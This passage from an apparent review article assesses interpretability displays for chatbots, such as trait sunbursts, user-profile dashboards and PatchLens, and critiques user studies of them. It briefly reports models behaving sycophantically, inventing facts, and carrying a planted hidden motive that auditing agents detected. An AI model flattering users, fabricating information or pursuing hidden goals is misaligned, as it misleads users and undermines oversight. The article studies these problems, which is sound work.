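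By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* found that features beat every alternative tested, including adjusted versions of the raw activations, by more than 0.1 on two collections of formal mathematics. Features can therefore add something for certain tasks, though matching mathematical statements is very different from explaining a chatbot's reply.

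A model's own neurons are another baseline. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an older image model, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. The model's size and training data stayed the same. If language models turn out to be similar, the designer of a concept map will have to show that a second network reveals more than the model's own neurons do.

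The simplest alternative is to have a language model read the text. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kempf and colleagues that compared two ways of finding differences between two models. One compared the models' features. The other gave a language model both models' replies to the same prompts and asked it to suggest how they differed. Reading the replies did as well on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour, without access to the models' internals. But it can find only differences that appear in the replies, so it can't replace a display meant to reveal what a reply leaves out.

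Tools that turn activations into sentences need this comparison most, because they may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then infer an explanation from it, as any reader could. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common in existing tools. The auditing results for natural language autoencoders are more encouraging, because access to the descriptions helped agents find a hidden motive.

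A reading that passes all these tests may still lose its value if developers train models against it, because training could change the reading without changing the behaviour.

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies described so far ran the test on that kind of display.

| Display | Do randomised weights change it? | Does it predict behaviour on new prompts? | Does changing the quantity have the implied effect? | Does it add to the text or a simple baseline? |
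|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept maps | Mixed: label scores barely change in larger models, but features stay tied to fewer words | Untested | Mixed: about 45% of strongly linked features pass a removal test | Mixed: features help with some matching tasks but have no consistent advantage over probes |
| Gauges | Untested | Mixed: near-perfect for a planted behaviour, moderate for the assistant scale | Mixed: steering often works but sometimes has the opposite effect | Failed for user attributes, where wording alone did as well; untested for traits |
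| Word grids and lists | Untested | Mixed: some words reveal unspoken steps, but others play no part in the reply | Mixed: swapping words gave the expected answer in 54 to 70% of two-step questions | Untested |
| Attribution displays | Mixed: on images, plain gradients pass and Guided Backpropagation usually fails; untested for graphs | Mixed: a head's label can hold in a narrow test and fail in ordinary text | Mixed: some swaps work as predicted, but attention weights can change with little effect | Untested |

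## Experiments with people who are not specialists

A display that matches what a model computes can still be useless if people misread or ignore it. Researchers have tried four of the prototypes described so far (TalkTuner, the two sunburst displays and PatchLens) on people who don't work in interpretability. The studies measured different things, from whether people liked a dashboard to how many quiz questions they could answer.

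### Seeing and changing the model's picture of the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports the TalkTuner study, which had 19 participants. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and all had used chatbots before. Each asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task in a plain chat window, one with a dashboard that showed the model's estimates of them, and one with a dashboard that also let them change the estimates. They said what they were thinking as they worked, and the team interviewed them afterwards.

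Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had an internal profile of them, or that the profile was so accurate. Many then used the controls to see how the chatbot would answer someone else, and nearly half found answers they considered biased. One man who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day one when he set his socioeconomic status to low. The team hadn't expected that kind of bias. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers that way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

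Each of these discoveries is based on only one or two answers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ in length or detail even if nobody changes the controls. The team's separate test of the controls removed this randomness and showed that the settings affect answers, but it can't confirm what any one participant noticed.

Participants liked having control, and five said without prompting that they preferred the buttons to typing a long description of themselves. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their desire to see the model's estimates at 6.11 on average and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. They were more willing to use the full dashboard than the plain chat window, but everyone seems to have used the plain window first, so growing familiarity may have raised the dashboard's ratings.

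Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of such guesses for advertising. One said that wrong guesses could hurt, since a man whose friends tease him for being feminine might not enjoy hearing the same from a chatbot. Another thought that a poor person might dislike having to correct a wrong guess by entering "low" by hand. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was right about men 70.4 per cent of the time and about women 58.6 per cent, though with 19 people this gap could easily be due to chance. Still, one woman who felt misunderstood by the dashboard said that if the model was going to have a picture of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to correct it.

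Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had classified them. This is a doubtful basis for trust, since a chatbot can classify a user's age correctly and still give bad advice about exercise. Trust also fell when people found stereotypes. Nobody checked the quality of the advice, so the study doesn't show whether either change in trust was justified. The team designed the study to collect reactions and ideas from a small group, and it did that well.

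### Predicting a chatbot's personality from its instructions

Karny and colleagues tested the static sunburst in a controlled experiment in 2025 with 80 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then predicted where the chatbot would fall on eight scales, such as the one from sycophantic to honest. After that, 42 people saw the sunburst for their prompt, and the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could rewrite the prompt.

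Participants made their predictions before seeing a sunburst, so the results show how well people predict traits without one. They judged relative levels fairly well, tending to predict more of a trait for prompts that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They judged absolute levels less well, and their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and humour than the scores showed, and less sycophancy and seriousness.

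The 15 traits are the two ends of eight scales, leaving out "toxic", which no prompt activated. The count of eleven out of fifteen therefore includes some mistakes twice, because someone who expects too much humour will usually also expect too little seriousness. The eleven include three such pairs, so there were still errors on all eight scales.

Some of the error may have arisen because participants could not have known that a full bar stood for the most extreme score in the team's own tests. Someone who gives a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy may mean that it is very kind, and a score of 50 per cent on the team's scale could describe the same chatbot. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that their answer scale was coarse, which may have pushed the predictions towards the extremes. Neither problem affects the correlations much, so they are the more reliable result.

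The sunburst had no detectable effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't (p = .78, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect). The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages, and their final chatbots had similar trait scores.

The sunburst may still affect how often people rewrite their prompts. The reported averages and spreads give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 fewer prompts per person with the sunburst to about 0.5 more. People without it made only 0.58 rewrites on average, so half a prompt more would nearly double that number. The procedure also discouraged changes, because each new prompt erased the chat, and people in the sunburst group had to generate a new chart as well. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy,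 since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable supportive chatbot. Both groups rated their satisfaction with what they had made at about 6 out of 7.

The sunburst group did report more trust in their chatbots afterwards, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But the evidence for this effect is weak. The sunburst group had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust from before to after the chat didn't differ significantly between the groups. Trust after the chat was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance (p = .042). If there were no real effects, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time.

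The increase, if real, isn't clearly a good thing, because the chart included a wedge for hallucination, the trait its scores tracked worst. Participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to see it again, but people can like a chart that gives them little information.

Participants also didn't predict the traits again after seeing the sunburst chart, so the experiment can't show whether the chart improved their predictions. It shows only that the chart didn't make them feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

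### A display that follows the conversation

In the 2026 experiment, people rated the chatbot before and after talking to it. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 people from Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, 81 people saw only a list of traits with definitions. In the second, 85 saw a static sunburst based on the system prompt. In the third, 80 saw the full moving display, with the drift panel and cues.

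Each participant did two sessions, the first without a display to provide a baseline for that person. Participants talked to a helpful assistant in one session and a role-play character in the other. In each session, they read the system prompt, rated six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes about anything they liked and then rated the traits again.

The main outcome was calibration error, which compares a person's ratings with the display's own scores after putting both on a scale from −1 to 1:

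error = √( sum of (rating − score)² / 6 )

Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. A score can change at every turn, so the team compared the final ratings with the initial score, the last score and the average over the conversation. They chose the average as the main reference.

In the first session, people's ratings were further from the scores after the chat than before it. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-play character.

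In the second session, people with either display had lower errors than people with none (d = −0.36, p = .008). The effect is modest. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the displays had no effect. People with the moving display had lower errors than people with the static one by a similar margin (d = −0.32, p = .037), but this difference was not significant when the team used the initial or last score as the reference.

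The displays helped mainly in the role-play conversations. Karny and colleagues explain that the role-play character is more changeable, so information about how it changes is more useful. But in their simulations, a message moved the character's scores by 0.25 on average, only slightly more than the 0.23 for the assistant. People also made larger errors about the role-play character to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

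The team didn't preregister the study by publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They say they planned the two main comparisons in advance, but readers can't check when they chose the average score as the main reference. This matters most for the advantage of the moving display over the static one, which was significant for only one of three reference scores. A standard correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .017. The result doesn't meet that threshold, even after adjustment for people's first-session errors (p = .018).

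People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, although their ratings were no more accurate by the study's measure. Confidence did not rise among people with a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays temper overconfidence. This is plausible, but they report the change within each group, not a direct test of whether the change differed between groups.

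### Reading the answer off the screen

The experiment's main weakness is that it grades people's ratings against the same scores that the display shows them. People who see these scores should do better, whether or not the scores are right.

An experiment that measures error as the distance between a person's rating and a gauge's score can count a broken gauge as a success. For example, a broken gauge might show a made-up score of −0.4 for a chatbot's empathy. Someone who reads the chatbot's replies without seeing the gauge rates its empathy at +0.6, an error of 1. A second person, who would have given the same rating, sees the gauge and lowers theirs to +0.1. Their error falls to 0.5, even though the made-up score has misled them.

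Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't simply copy an answer, because the instructions told them to judge the model's behaviour over the entire conversation, which meant combining what they had seen at many turns.

The instructions don't clearly support this. The post-chat form asked people to "rate the activation level (-10 to +10) for each trait", now that they had observed the conversation. Karny and colleagues say they didn't ask participants to assess the beginning, the end or the average of the conversation specifically. Before the chat, they had told people to pay attention to how the chatbot's personality changed, which might encourage an overall judgement. But someone who rated the chatbot as it was at the end would also have followed the instructions.

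The results give the reply some support. If people with the moving display had mostly copied the last sunburst, they should have come closer to the last score than people with the static chart. They did not come significantly closer, which makes simple copying less likely, though a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

People could also have copied an average. Clicking through the six traits in the drift panel and judging the middle of each line of dots by eye would have given them a good estimate of the average scores. The rating form appeared in the chat area of the same interface, so they could have done this while filling it in if the panel beside it stayed visible. The paper doesn't make clear whether the panel stayed visible.

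Even if the reply is right about how people made their ratings, it doesn't remove the circularity. Someone who watched the broken gauge for ten turns would also need attention and memory to combine the ten readings, but the result would still be a summary of made-up numbers.

The displays may also have helped by showing people the scale of the scores. Suppose every score in a conversation has a size of about 0.5, and a participant rates every trait on the correct side at 1. That person understands the chatbot but has an error of about 0.5, the same as someone who leaves every slider at zero. A sunburst shows that most wedges are of medium length, so a person who sees one could reduce the error just by giving more moderate ratings. People without a display had no way to learn this. The gains fit this explanation, since people with a display came closer to the initial, last and average scores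 by almost the same amount (d = −0.34, −0.35 and −0.36). They don't prove it, because these figures pool the static and moving displays, which might help in different ways.

### The case of participant P224

One of the four participants Karny and colleagues describe in detail, P224, had the moving display and the role-play character, and asked for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the display but chose to rely on the text, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded and know whether it was honest". P224 found the chatbot very kind and rated its empathy at +1, the maximum.

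The model's empathy score was negative at every turn. It averaged −0.38 and fell to −0.64 at the sixth turn, where the display flagged the change. The study therefore counted P224's rating as off by 1.38. That miss alone would produce an overall error of 0.56, even if the other five ratings were perfect. P224 ranked in the 12th percentile for calibration, which the paper presents as a failure to use the information on the screen.

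But Karny and colleagues also write that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. Participant P224 was asked about a chatbot's empathy, read supportive replies and called the chatbot empathetic. That answer is a mistake only if the score is a better guide to empathy than the model's words.

The model may have been in a state that its tone concealed and that would matter later. If so, it should, for example, become colder or give worse advice more often after turns with warm text and a low score than after turns with warm text and a high score. The paper reports no such test.

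The gauge could also be wrong, because its zero may not be halfway between empathetic and unempathetic. If the true midpoint were −0.5, a score of −0.38 would be slightly empathetic. The score is also only a prediction of the reply.

Another participant's rating supports the gauge. P146 saw only the static sunburst, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic at +0.08. When P146 changed the subject to personal finance, the hidden score dropped to −0.65 and stayed low. P146 found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. They had only the text and an outdated chart to go on, so they can't have copied the score.

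P229, the paper's example of good use of the moving display, watched the readings swing with each new question about politics or retirement savings. This participant had expected an empathetic chatbot (+0.4) but rated it at −0.4 afterwards, close to the average score of −0.46. This case is harder to interpret because P229 may have noticed that the replies were impersonal or may have trusted the chart, and either could have led to the same rating.

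The risk of relying on the display is clearer with static charts, which showed only the prediction from the system prompt. Participant P234 used the chart to guide the final ratings and called the model mildly sycophantic, although the score was strongly on the honest side on 10 of 13 turns. P234's ratings had hardly changed since before the chat.

Four hand-picked cases can't show how common any of this is, and Karny and colleagues don't claim they do. The figures for these cases also need checking, because their example of a static-chart user with a low error has an error of 0.53, which is higher than the average of 0.33 they give for people with a display.

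### Learning how a model works

PatchLens, by contrast, is meant to teach its users how language models produce text, so a quiz can test them without using the display's readings as the correct answers.

Before building it, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B through a programming notebook and then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One tested for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several middle layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

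The same student wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions about the model in general from this. The others had similar trouble. They could easily write a single prompt but struggled to design an experiment that used many. Ten of the 13 knew little or nothing about heat maps, and several wanted to change the model's activity as well as look at it. PatchLens was developed in response to these difficulties.

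The students who were most confident at the start that they could explain how a model writes text were less confident after the workshop. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as students correcting an inflated view of what they knew, since the same students were making competent observations. That seems reasonable, but the group was tiny and came from one discipline.

The main trial had 61 participants from Prolific, none with formal training in AI. Thirty-two used PatchLens with a guided tutorial on a model with 70 billion weights. The other 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that shows how the parts of a small model, GPT-2, fit together. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models, such as whether a model's confidence means it is correct.

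| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Topics where self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The difference in quiz scores was −1.22 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. Because the interval includes zero, the trial doesn't show that either tool taught more, but it doesn't show that they were equal either. PatchLens could be nearly three questions worse, but is unlikely to be more than about a third of a question better. The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of 2.2 questions or more.

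Several things may have biased the comparison. One question used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Dropping that question reduced the gap to 0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI to begin with, but adjusting for this barely changed the gap. When Lincroft and colleagues put back six people they had excluded, mostly for suspicious survey entries, the gap fell to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis.

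The quiz also covered only what both tools could teach. It didn't measure anything people learned from the features that distinguish PatchLens, which are watching words change across layers and moving an activation between prompts. Participants didn't take a quiz beforehand, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned.

The two groups differed most clearly in what they typed. PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one and otherwise mostly added words to the tool's default sentence. Many PatchLens users kept the form of an example and changed its content. After an example about a favourite colour the user had supposedly mentioned earlier, one person asked the model for their mother's name, claiming to have told it the day before.

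This is good evidence that people without training will experiment on a model if a tool shows them how, but weaker evidence about the effect of the display itself. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that learners try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a working example, and nine of its users never ran a prompt. They might have experimented much more if the tool had included the same tutorial suggestions.

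The self-ratings raise a concern about false confidence, because PatchLens users felt at least as knowledgeable as the Transformer Explainer group but scored lower on the quiz. To compare the ratings with quiz results, Lincroft and colleagues converted the five-point scale to percentages, so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 100. The PatchLens group's average rating of 3.45 becomes about 61 per cent, slightly above its quiz accuracy of 57 per cent. The Transformer Explainer group's average of 3.30 becomes about 58 per cent, well below its accuracy of 67 per cent.

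But the conversion is only a convenience, since someone who picks the middle option isn't claiming to be right half the time. Also, six of the nine topics had only one question each. The ratings were almost the same in both groups and on every topic, so the six-to-one difference in topics comes mainly from the quiz scores. The difference in those scores is uncertain, so the trial doesn't establish that PatchLens makes people overconfident.

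People's comments suggest that the two tools are difficult in different ways. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of the others. One spent a long time dragging cells and doubted that it had ever worked. Transformer Explainer users complained far more often about jargon and lacking background knowledge. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. Lincroft and colleagues suggest teaching the architecture first and the interventions afterwards, which would use each tool for what it does best.

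### Comparing the evidence

The four experiments differ in what they compared and in what they counted as success.

| Display | Participants | Model | Compared with | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | 19 | Llama-2-Chat-13B | A plain chat window | Opinions and comments |
| Static sunburst | 80 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | A list of traits | Number of prompts, trust |
| Moving sunburst | 246 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A list of traits, a static sunburst | Agreement with the display's scores |
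| PatchLens | 61 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Transformer Explainer | Quiz scores, prompts written |

The largest study used the most circular measure. The PatchLens quiz was the most independent measure, but that study had no group without a visual tool. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how much each study adds.

All four studies used open models because the software needs access to the activations. Three of the models are small, and even the 70-billion-weight model used in PatchLens is far less capable than the chatbots many people use today. The gauges may work better or worse on a more capable model. People may also behave differently, since they have less reason to look at a panel beside a chatbot that is fluent and usually correct.

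The sessions were also short. The sunburst studies allowed ten minutes for each chat, and the PatchLens trial took a median of 54 minutes, including the questionnaires. Someone who constantly checks a new display for ten minutes may ignore it after a week, or may get better at reading it. Karny and colleagues point out that the conversations they worry about most, those with companion chatbots, last for days or longer.

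A stronger test of a trait gauge would have independent judges read the conversations without seeing any scores and rate how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbot was. It would also show one group of participants a sham gauge with readings from someone else's conversation. If participants' ratings were closer to the judges' with the real gauge than with the sham gauge or none, the real readings would have helped them judge the replies more accurately. For traits that a reply might hide, the judges would need to see what the model did later, such as whether it gave in when the user insisted on a false claim. The test could then ask participants to decide whether to follow the chatbot's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often each group made the right choice.

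## False impressions that a display can give

Even an accurate display can mislead users, because people judge a reading partly by its appearance, its label and the technology behind it. Some of the most relevant research is about pictures of the human brain.

### A picture as evidence

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) tested whether a brain image makes a scientific claim more convincing. Students read short news-style articles about invented brain studies. One article argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, a region at the side of the brain. This is a bad argument because two activities can use the same region without one improving the other.

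Each student read one article with a coloured brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the reasoning made sense. The pictures only repeated information already in the text, but students rated the reasoning highest when the article had a brain image. Bar graphs made no difference to the ratings. Two more experiments varied the comparison and the article.

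| Article | Students | Brain image compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented studies | 156 | A bar graph, or no picture | 0.26 |
| Invented studies | 128 | A coloured map of brain activity that looks less like a brain | 0.20 |
| A real BBC report on lie detection | 108 | No picture | 0.40 |

These effects are small to medium, and the evidence for the smallest is weak because its test statistic (t = 1.85) is significant only in a one-tailed test, which doesn't check for an effect in the opposite direction.

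Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had trouble reproducing the result when they tried to build on it. They then repeated the BBC experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their data with the original data, a brain image raised agreement with the article's conclusion by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

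Words about the brain had a clearer effect. Michael and colleagues also repeated a study by Weisberg and colleagues, who had added irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations of psychological findings. Across the original and five repeats, the added neuroscience raised satisfaction ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, follow-up work found that the effect didn't depend on the explanation's length or on jargon. The BBC article was already full of neuroscience, so its wording may have persuaded readers before they looked at the picture.

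Munoz, writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, reports that Hook and Farah found in 2013 that neuroscience may be especially persuasive, but that brain images don't necessarily make it more so. A 2013 commentary from the US radio station KNKX cites work by Schweitzer and colleagues in which images did have an effect under some conditions. The commentary suggests that this may happen when the images stand out and people have no better way to judge the research.

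A display of a model's activity may make a text more convincing, even though studies have failed to replicate that effect with brain images. Michael and colleagues suggest that a picture of the frontal lobes may mean no more to most people than an ink blot. Pictures that connect with what people already know make a text easier to follow, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. A wedge labelled "empathetic" is much easier to connect with everyday experience than a patch of colour on a brain.

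The sunburst experiments can't show how much of this applies to language models, because no group saw the same scores as text. A better test would show everyone the reading "empathy: 60 per cent", but vary whether it appears as a chart and whether a caption attributes it to the model's neural activity. If the brain research is a good guide, the caption could matter more than the chart.

### Seeing and understanding

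People often think they understand a familiar device, such as a zip, until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. The philosophy students who lost confidence after looking inside a model in the PatchLens workshop may have been losing this illusion. A display could also strengthen it. Someone who follows the arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" may feel that they know how the model answers questions, although the graph doesn't show what determined where the model attended.

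Technical training doesn't remove the problem. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used interpretability plots. According to Lincroft and colleagues' summary, these practitioners trusted the tools' output too much and used it for purposes the methods don't support. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which ordinary users consistently misread heat maps, assuming a highlighted region had caused the model's answer when the model didn't rely on it.

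Studies of language models suggest that people respond more to how an explanation is presented than to whether it is accurate. In the research that Karny and colleagues review, text explanations increased trust in a model's answers even when they didn't match what the model had done. Seeing a chain of thought increased people's trust and confidence when the reasoning was correct, but trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, not on how good the reasoning was. A user who likes a reply may therefore accept the panel beside it without much thought.

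Interaction doesn't guarantee understanding either. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who compared interactive web pages with static versions of the same material and with no lesson. The interactive pages improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. The interactive page on language models let users hide a word in a sentence and watch the model's guesses change, but scores on that topic fell in every group. The group with no lesson also declined, so the pages probably didn't cause the drop, but they didn't prevent it.

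Comments from the 2025 sunburst study show how a chart can feel informative. One participant who saw the chart wrote that the program "opened my eyes to how ai works a bit more". Another had asked for truth and honesty in the system prompt, saw from the chart that the chatbot wasn't giving them priority, and then received false information. The chart must have looked to that person like a successful warning. But the scores for hallucination and sycophancy were among the three that tracked their traits worst. Small models also make false statements under all sorts of prompts, so even an inaccurate chart would sometimes seem right.

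In the 2026 study, people with the moving display said they checked it much more often than people with the static chart did (d = 0.68). They also rated it as more innovative but less clear. So how often people look at a display is a poor measure of how well they understand it.

People don't need to understand how a gauge works if it helps them make better decisions. Few drivers could explain the mechanism of a fuel gauge, but they still stop for petrol in time. This is the best defence of gauges, but it doesn't justify a display that mainly makes people feel better informed.

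### Human words for a number

On a sunburst, the word "empathetic" stands for a calculated trait score. Users will naturally read it as a description of character, and other parts of the display encourage this. In the 2025 version, the user's chosen avatar sits in the centre of the chart. One participant described learning how to adjust "her personality". In the 2026 version, the opposite of "robotic" is "human-like", so a chatbot with a casual style can get a wedge labelled "human-like".

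Huang and colleagues see the same danger in tools that turn activations into sentences. Describing what a model "believes" or "wants" encourages people to treat statistical structure as intention. They recommend the language of algorithms and computation instead, but say researchers still need to test whether it makes people less likely to attribute a mind to the model. The habit is hard to break even in their own paper, where imagined users of Latent Mirror ask what the system "believes" about their recurring behaviour.

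They also suggest that editing tools could make a model look deterministic, as if the same change always had the same result. This could replace one false impression with another. In the steering tests on Llama and Qwen, pushing a model in one direction sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect, so a control that looks fully dependable would be misleading.

The J-space research shows how wording can change the impression a finding makes. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether a model has experiences, but their title is less careful. It states that a model's representations "form a global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness. The newspaper Mint opened its report with the test in which the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". Mint wrote that the model "complied", then quoted the five numbers.

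The numbers show that the model counted, but they aren't evidence that it introspected. The words that appeared inside the model, such as "halfway" and "done", don't prove introspection either, because they also fit a system that keeps track of its place in a task, which counting requires. Mint's next paragraph is more sober and explains how a model turns text into tokens and numbers and passes them through layers. A reader who stopped at the opening could still think that researchers had watched a machine examine its own mind.

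Whether language models have experiences is an open question, and a trait gauge can't answer it. A high empathy score isn't evidence that a model feels concern, but the fact that the score is only a calculation doesn't show that the model feels nothing. McCabe and Castel point out that functional MRI, a scan used to study brain activity, is also indirect because it measures changes in blood oxygen, and that doesn't mean the person in the scanner has no feelings.

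Everyday words are short, and a user can act on them without training. "Empathetic" can also describe a way of writing, as in an empathetic letter, without implying anything about what the writer feels. A label such as "warm tone expected" would keep that meaning and make clear that the reading is a prediction about text.

### Traits, names and colours

A display that looks like a gauge can make users forget that someone chose what it measures. For the 2025 sunburst, Karny and colleagues chose five pairs of traits that people might care about in a chatbot and three that concern safety. For the 2026 version, they dropped hallucination and used four traits related to psychological safety and two related to style. A user who sees little red on the newer chart could conclude that the chatbot is reliable, even though the chart doesn't measure whether it invents facts.

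The colours add a judgement to each reading. Green marks traits that the designers consider desirable, such as "empathetic" and "respectful". Red marks potentially harmful ones, including "toxic", "sycophantic" and "romantic", and grey marks matters of style. Karny and colleagues made "romantic" red because romantic behaviour features in documented cases of harm from companion chatbots. But if someone asked a chatbot to help write a love story, the display would show red even when the chatbot was doing the job well.

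Green can be misleading too. Karny and colleagues cite research which found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and increased their errors. Someone who rewrites a system prompt to get more green might make the chatbot kinder but also more error-prone.

The names matter because each trait needs an opposite. The displays pair "sycophantic" with "honest", and any score below zero appears as honesty. But a chatbot can refuse to flatter its user and still say something false. A different team might have called the same end of the scale "blunt" or "critical", and a user would probably respond quite differently to a chatbot labelled 60 per cent critical rather than 60 per cent honest.

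The shape of the chart can exaggerate differences between scores, because a wedge gets wider as it gets longer. Suppose the wedges start one unit from the centre and a full wedge is one unit long. The coloured area of a full wedge is then proportional to 2² − 1² = 3, and that of a half-length wedge to 1.5² − 1² = 1.25. Doubling the score makes the area 2.4 times as large, so anyone who judges by the amount of colour will overestimate the difference. The outline, which Karny and colleagues want people to take in at a glance, also depends on the order of the traits around the circle, so moving "toxic" next to a different trait would change the outline without changing any score.

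Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that every visual display is an interpretation and should draw attention to that fact. She cites the media theorist Johanna Drucker, who compared using standard charts for things that need interpreting to measuring the warmth of an emotion with a thermometer. An empathy gauge is open to the same criticism. Benabdallah is collecting ways to draw a model's layers, including grids, strata, constellations and see-through overlays, to show that there is no single correct picture. Users would follow one token through the layers and write their own notes, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts. The work is still at the design stage. She plans to draw each token's path with methods such as UMAP, which would introduce the distortions of flat maps, and users could end up describing those distortions in their notes.

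Leaving out all such choices would produce something like the image of every number in Llama-2-7B, which nobody can interpret. Designers therefore have to make choices, and many of them have good reasons behind them. Designers can make these choices visible and let users change some of them, for example by picking the traits or switching off the colours. Karny and colleagues have suggested a standard set of trait readings for all chatbot platforms, similar to the nutrition label on food. People would get more practice at reading it, but one group's view of which traits matter would apply to everyone.

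### What a panel reveals about its user

A panel that shows users what a model has inferred about them can also show it to other people. Huang and colleagues note that language models can already work out sensitive facts such as location and income from harmless-looking text. A panel takes an inference that would be hard to find among millions of numbers and displays it as a label and a percentage, which a colleague can read over someone's shoulder and a company can store in a database. Huang and colleagues warn that companies could use inferred profiles for targeted advertising and for messages tailored to influence a particular person.

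A gauge of the model's traits can also reveal information about the user. Karny and colleagues describe a case in which someone writes "I have been feeling lonely recently" and the chatbot's romantic score rises. The drift panel would keep a dot linked to that message. Someone with only the scores could guess that the conversation had become personal. Software can keep these records even when users see no display. In the 2026 experiment, it calculated and stored the scores after every message for all participants, including those who saw only a list of traits. That was reasonable in a study people had consented to, but a commercial product could do the same.

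Controls that let people correct a display can also lead them to reveal more about themselves. If a panel wrongly shows someone's income as high and they change it to low, they have replaced a guess with a confirmed fact, which an advertiser would pay more for.

The strongest argument for showing the profile anyway is that hiding it keeps the user from finding out about the inference but doesn't stop the model from making it. Huang and colleagues want people to have the same rights over these representations as over other personal data, including the rights to see, correct, delete and transfer them. Deletion is the hardest to make meaningful, because even after a company erases a stored reading, the model can make the same inference again if it processes the same conversation. A safer design would calculate a reading only when the user asks for it, show it on that user's screen and not save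 it.

### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to state a reading's limits beside it. The hallucination wedge, for example, could carry a note that its scores fitted the test prompts poorly. None of the four user studies compared a display with and without such notes, but the experiments with the BBC article offer some indirect evidence. McCabe and Castel gave half their readers an extra paragraph in which an expert criticised the use of brain scans to catch criminals. These readers rated the headline lower as a summary (2.07 against 2.41 on the four-point scale), but they didn't agree significantly less with the article's conclusion.

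Among people in the replications who saw no brain image, average agreement ranged from 2.62 to 2.96 in the five experiments without the criticism and from 2.41 to 2.73 in the five with it. Michael and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two sets of experiments, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a specific warning can make people somewhat more cautious.

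A display can show uncertainty, for instance as a blurred edge or a band around each reading. The published validation figures indicate roughly how wide the bands should be. The typical error around the fitted straight line is √(1 − R²) times the overall spread of the scores. That is about 0.32 times the spread for the best-fitting trait on the 2025 sunburst, which has an R² of 0.90, and about 0.81 times the spread for hallucination, which has an R² of 0.34. The band for hallucination should therefore be roughly two and a half times as wide, and it would cover much of the scale. Even that width would understate the uncertainty in ordinary conversations, because the validation used system prompts written to express each trait.

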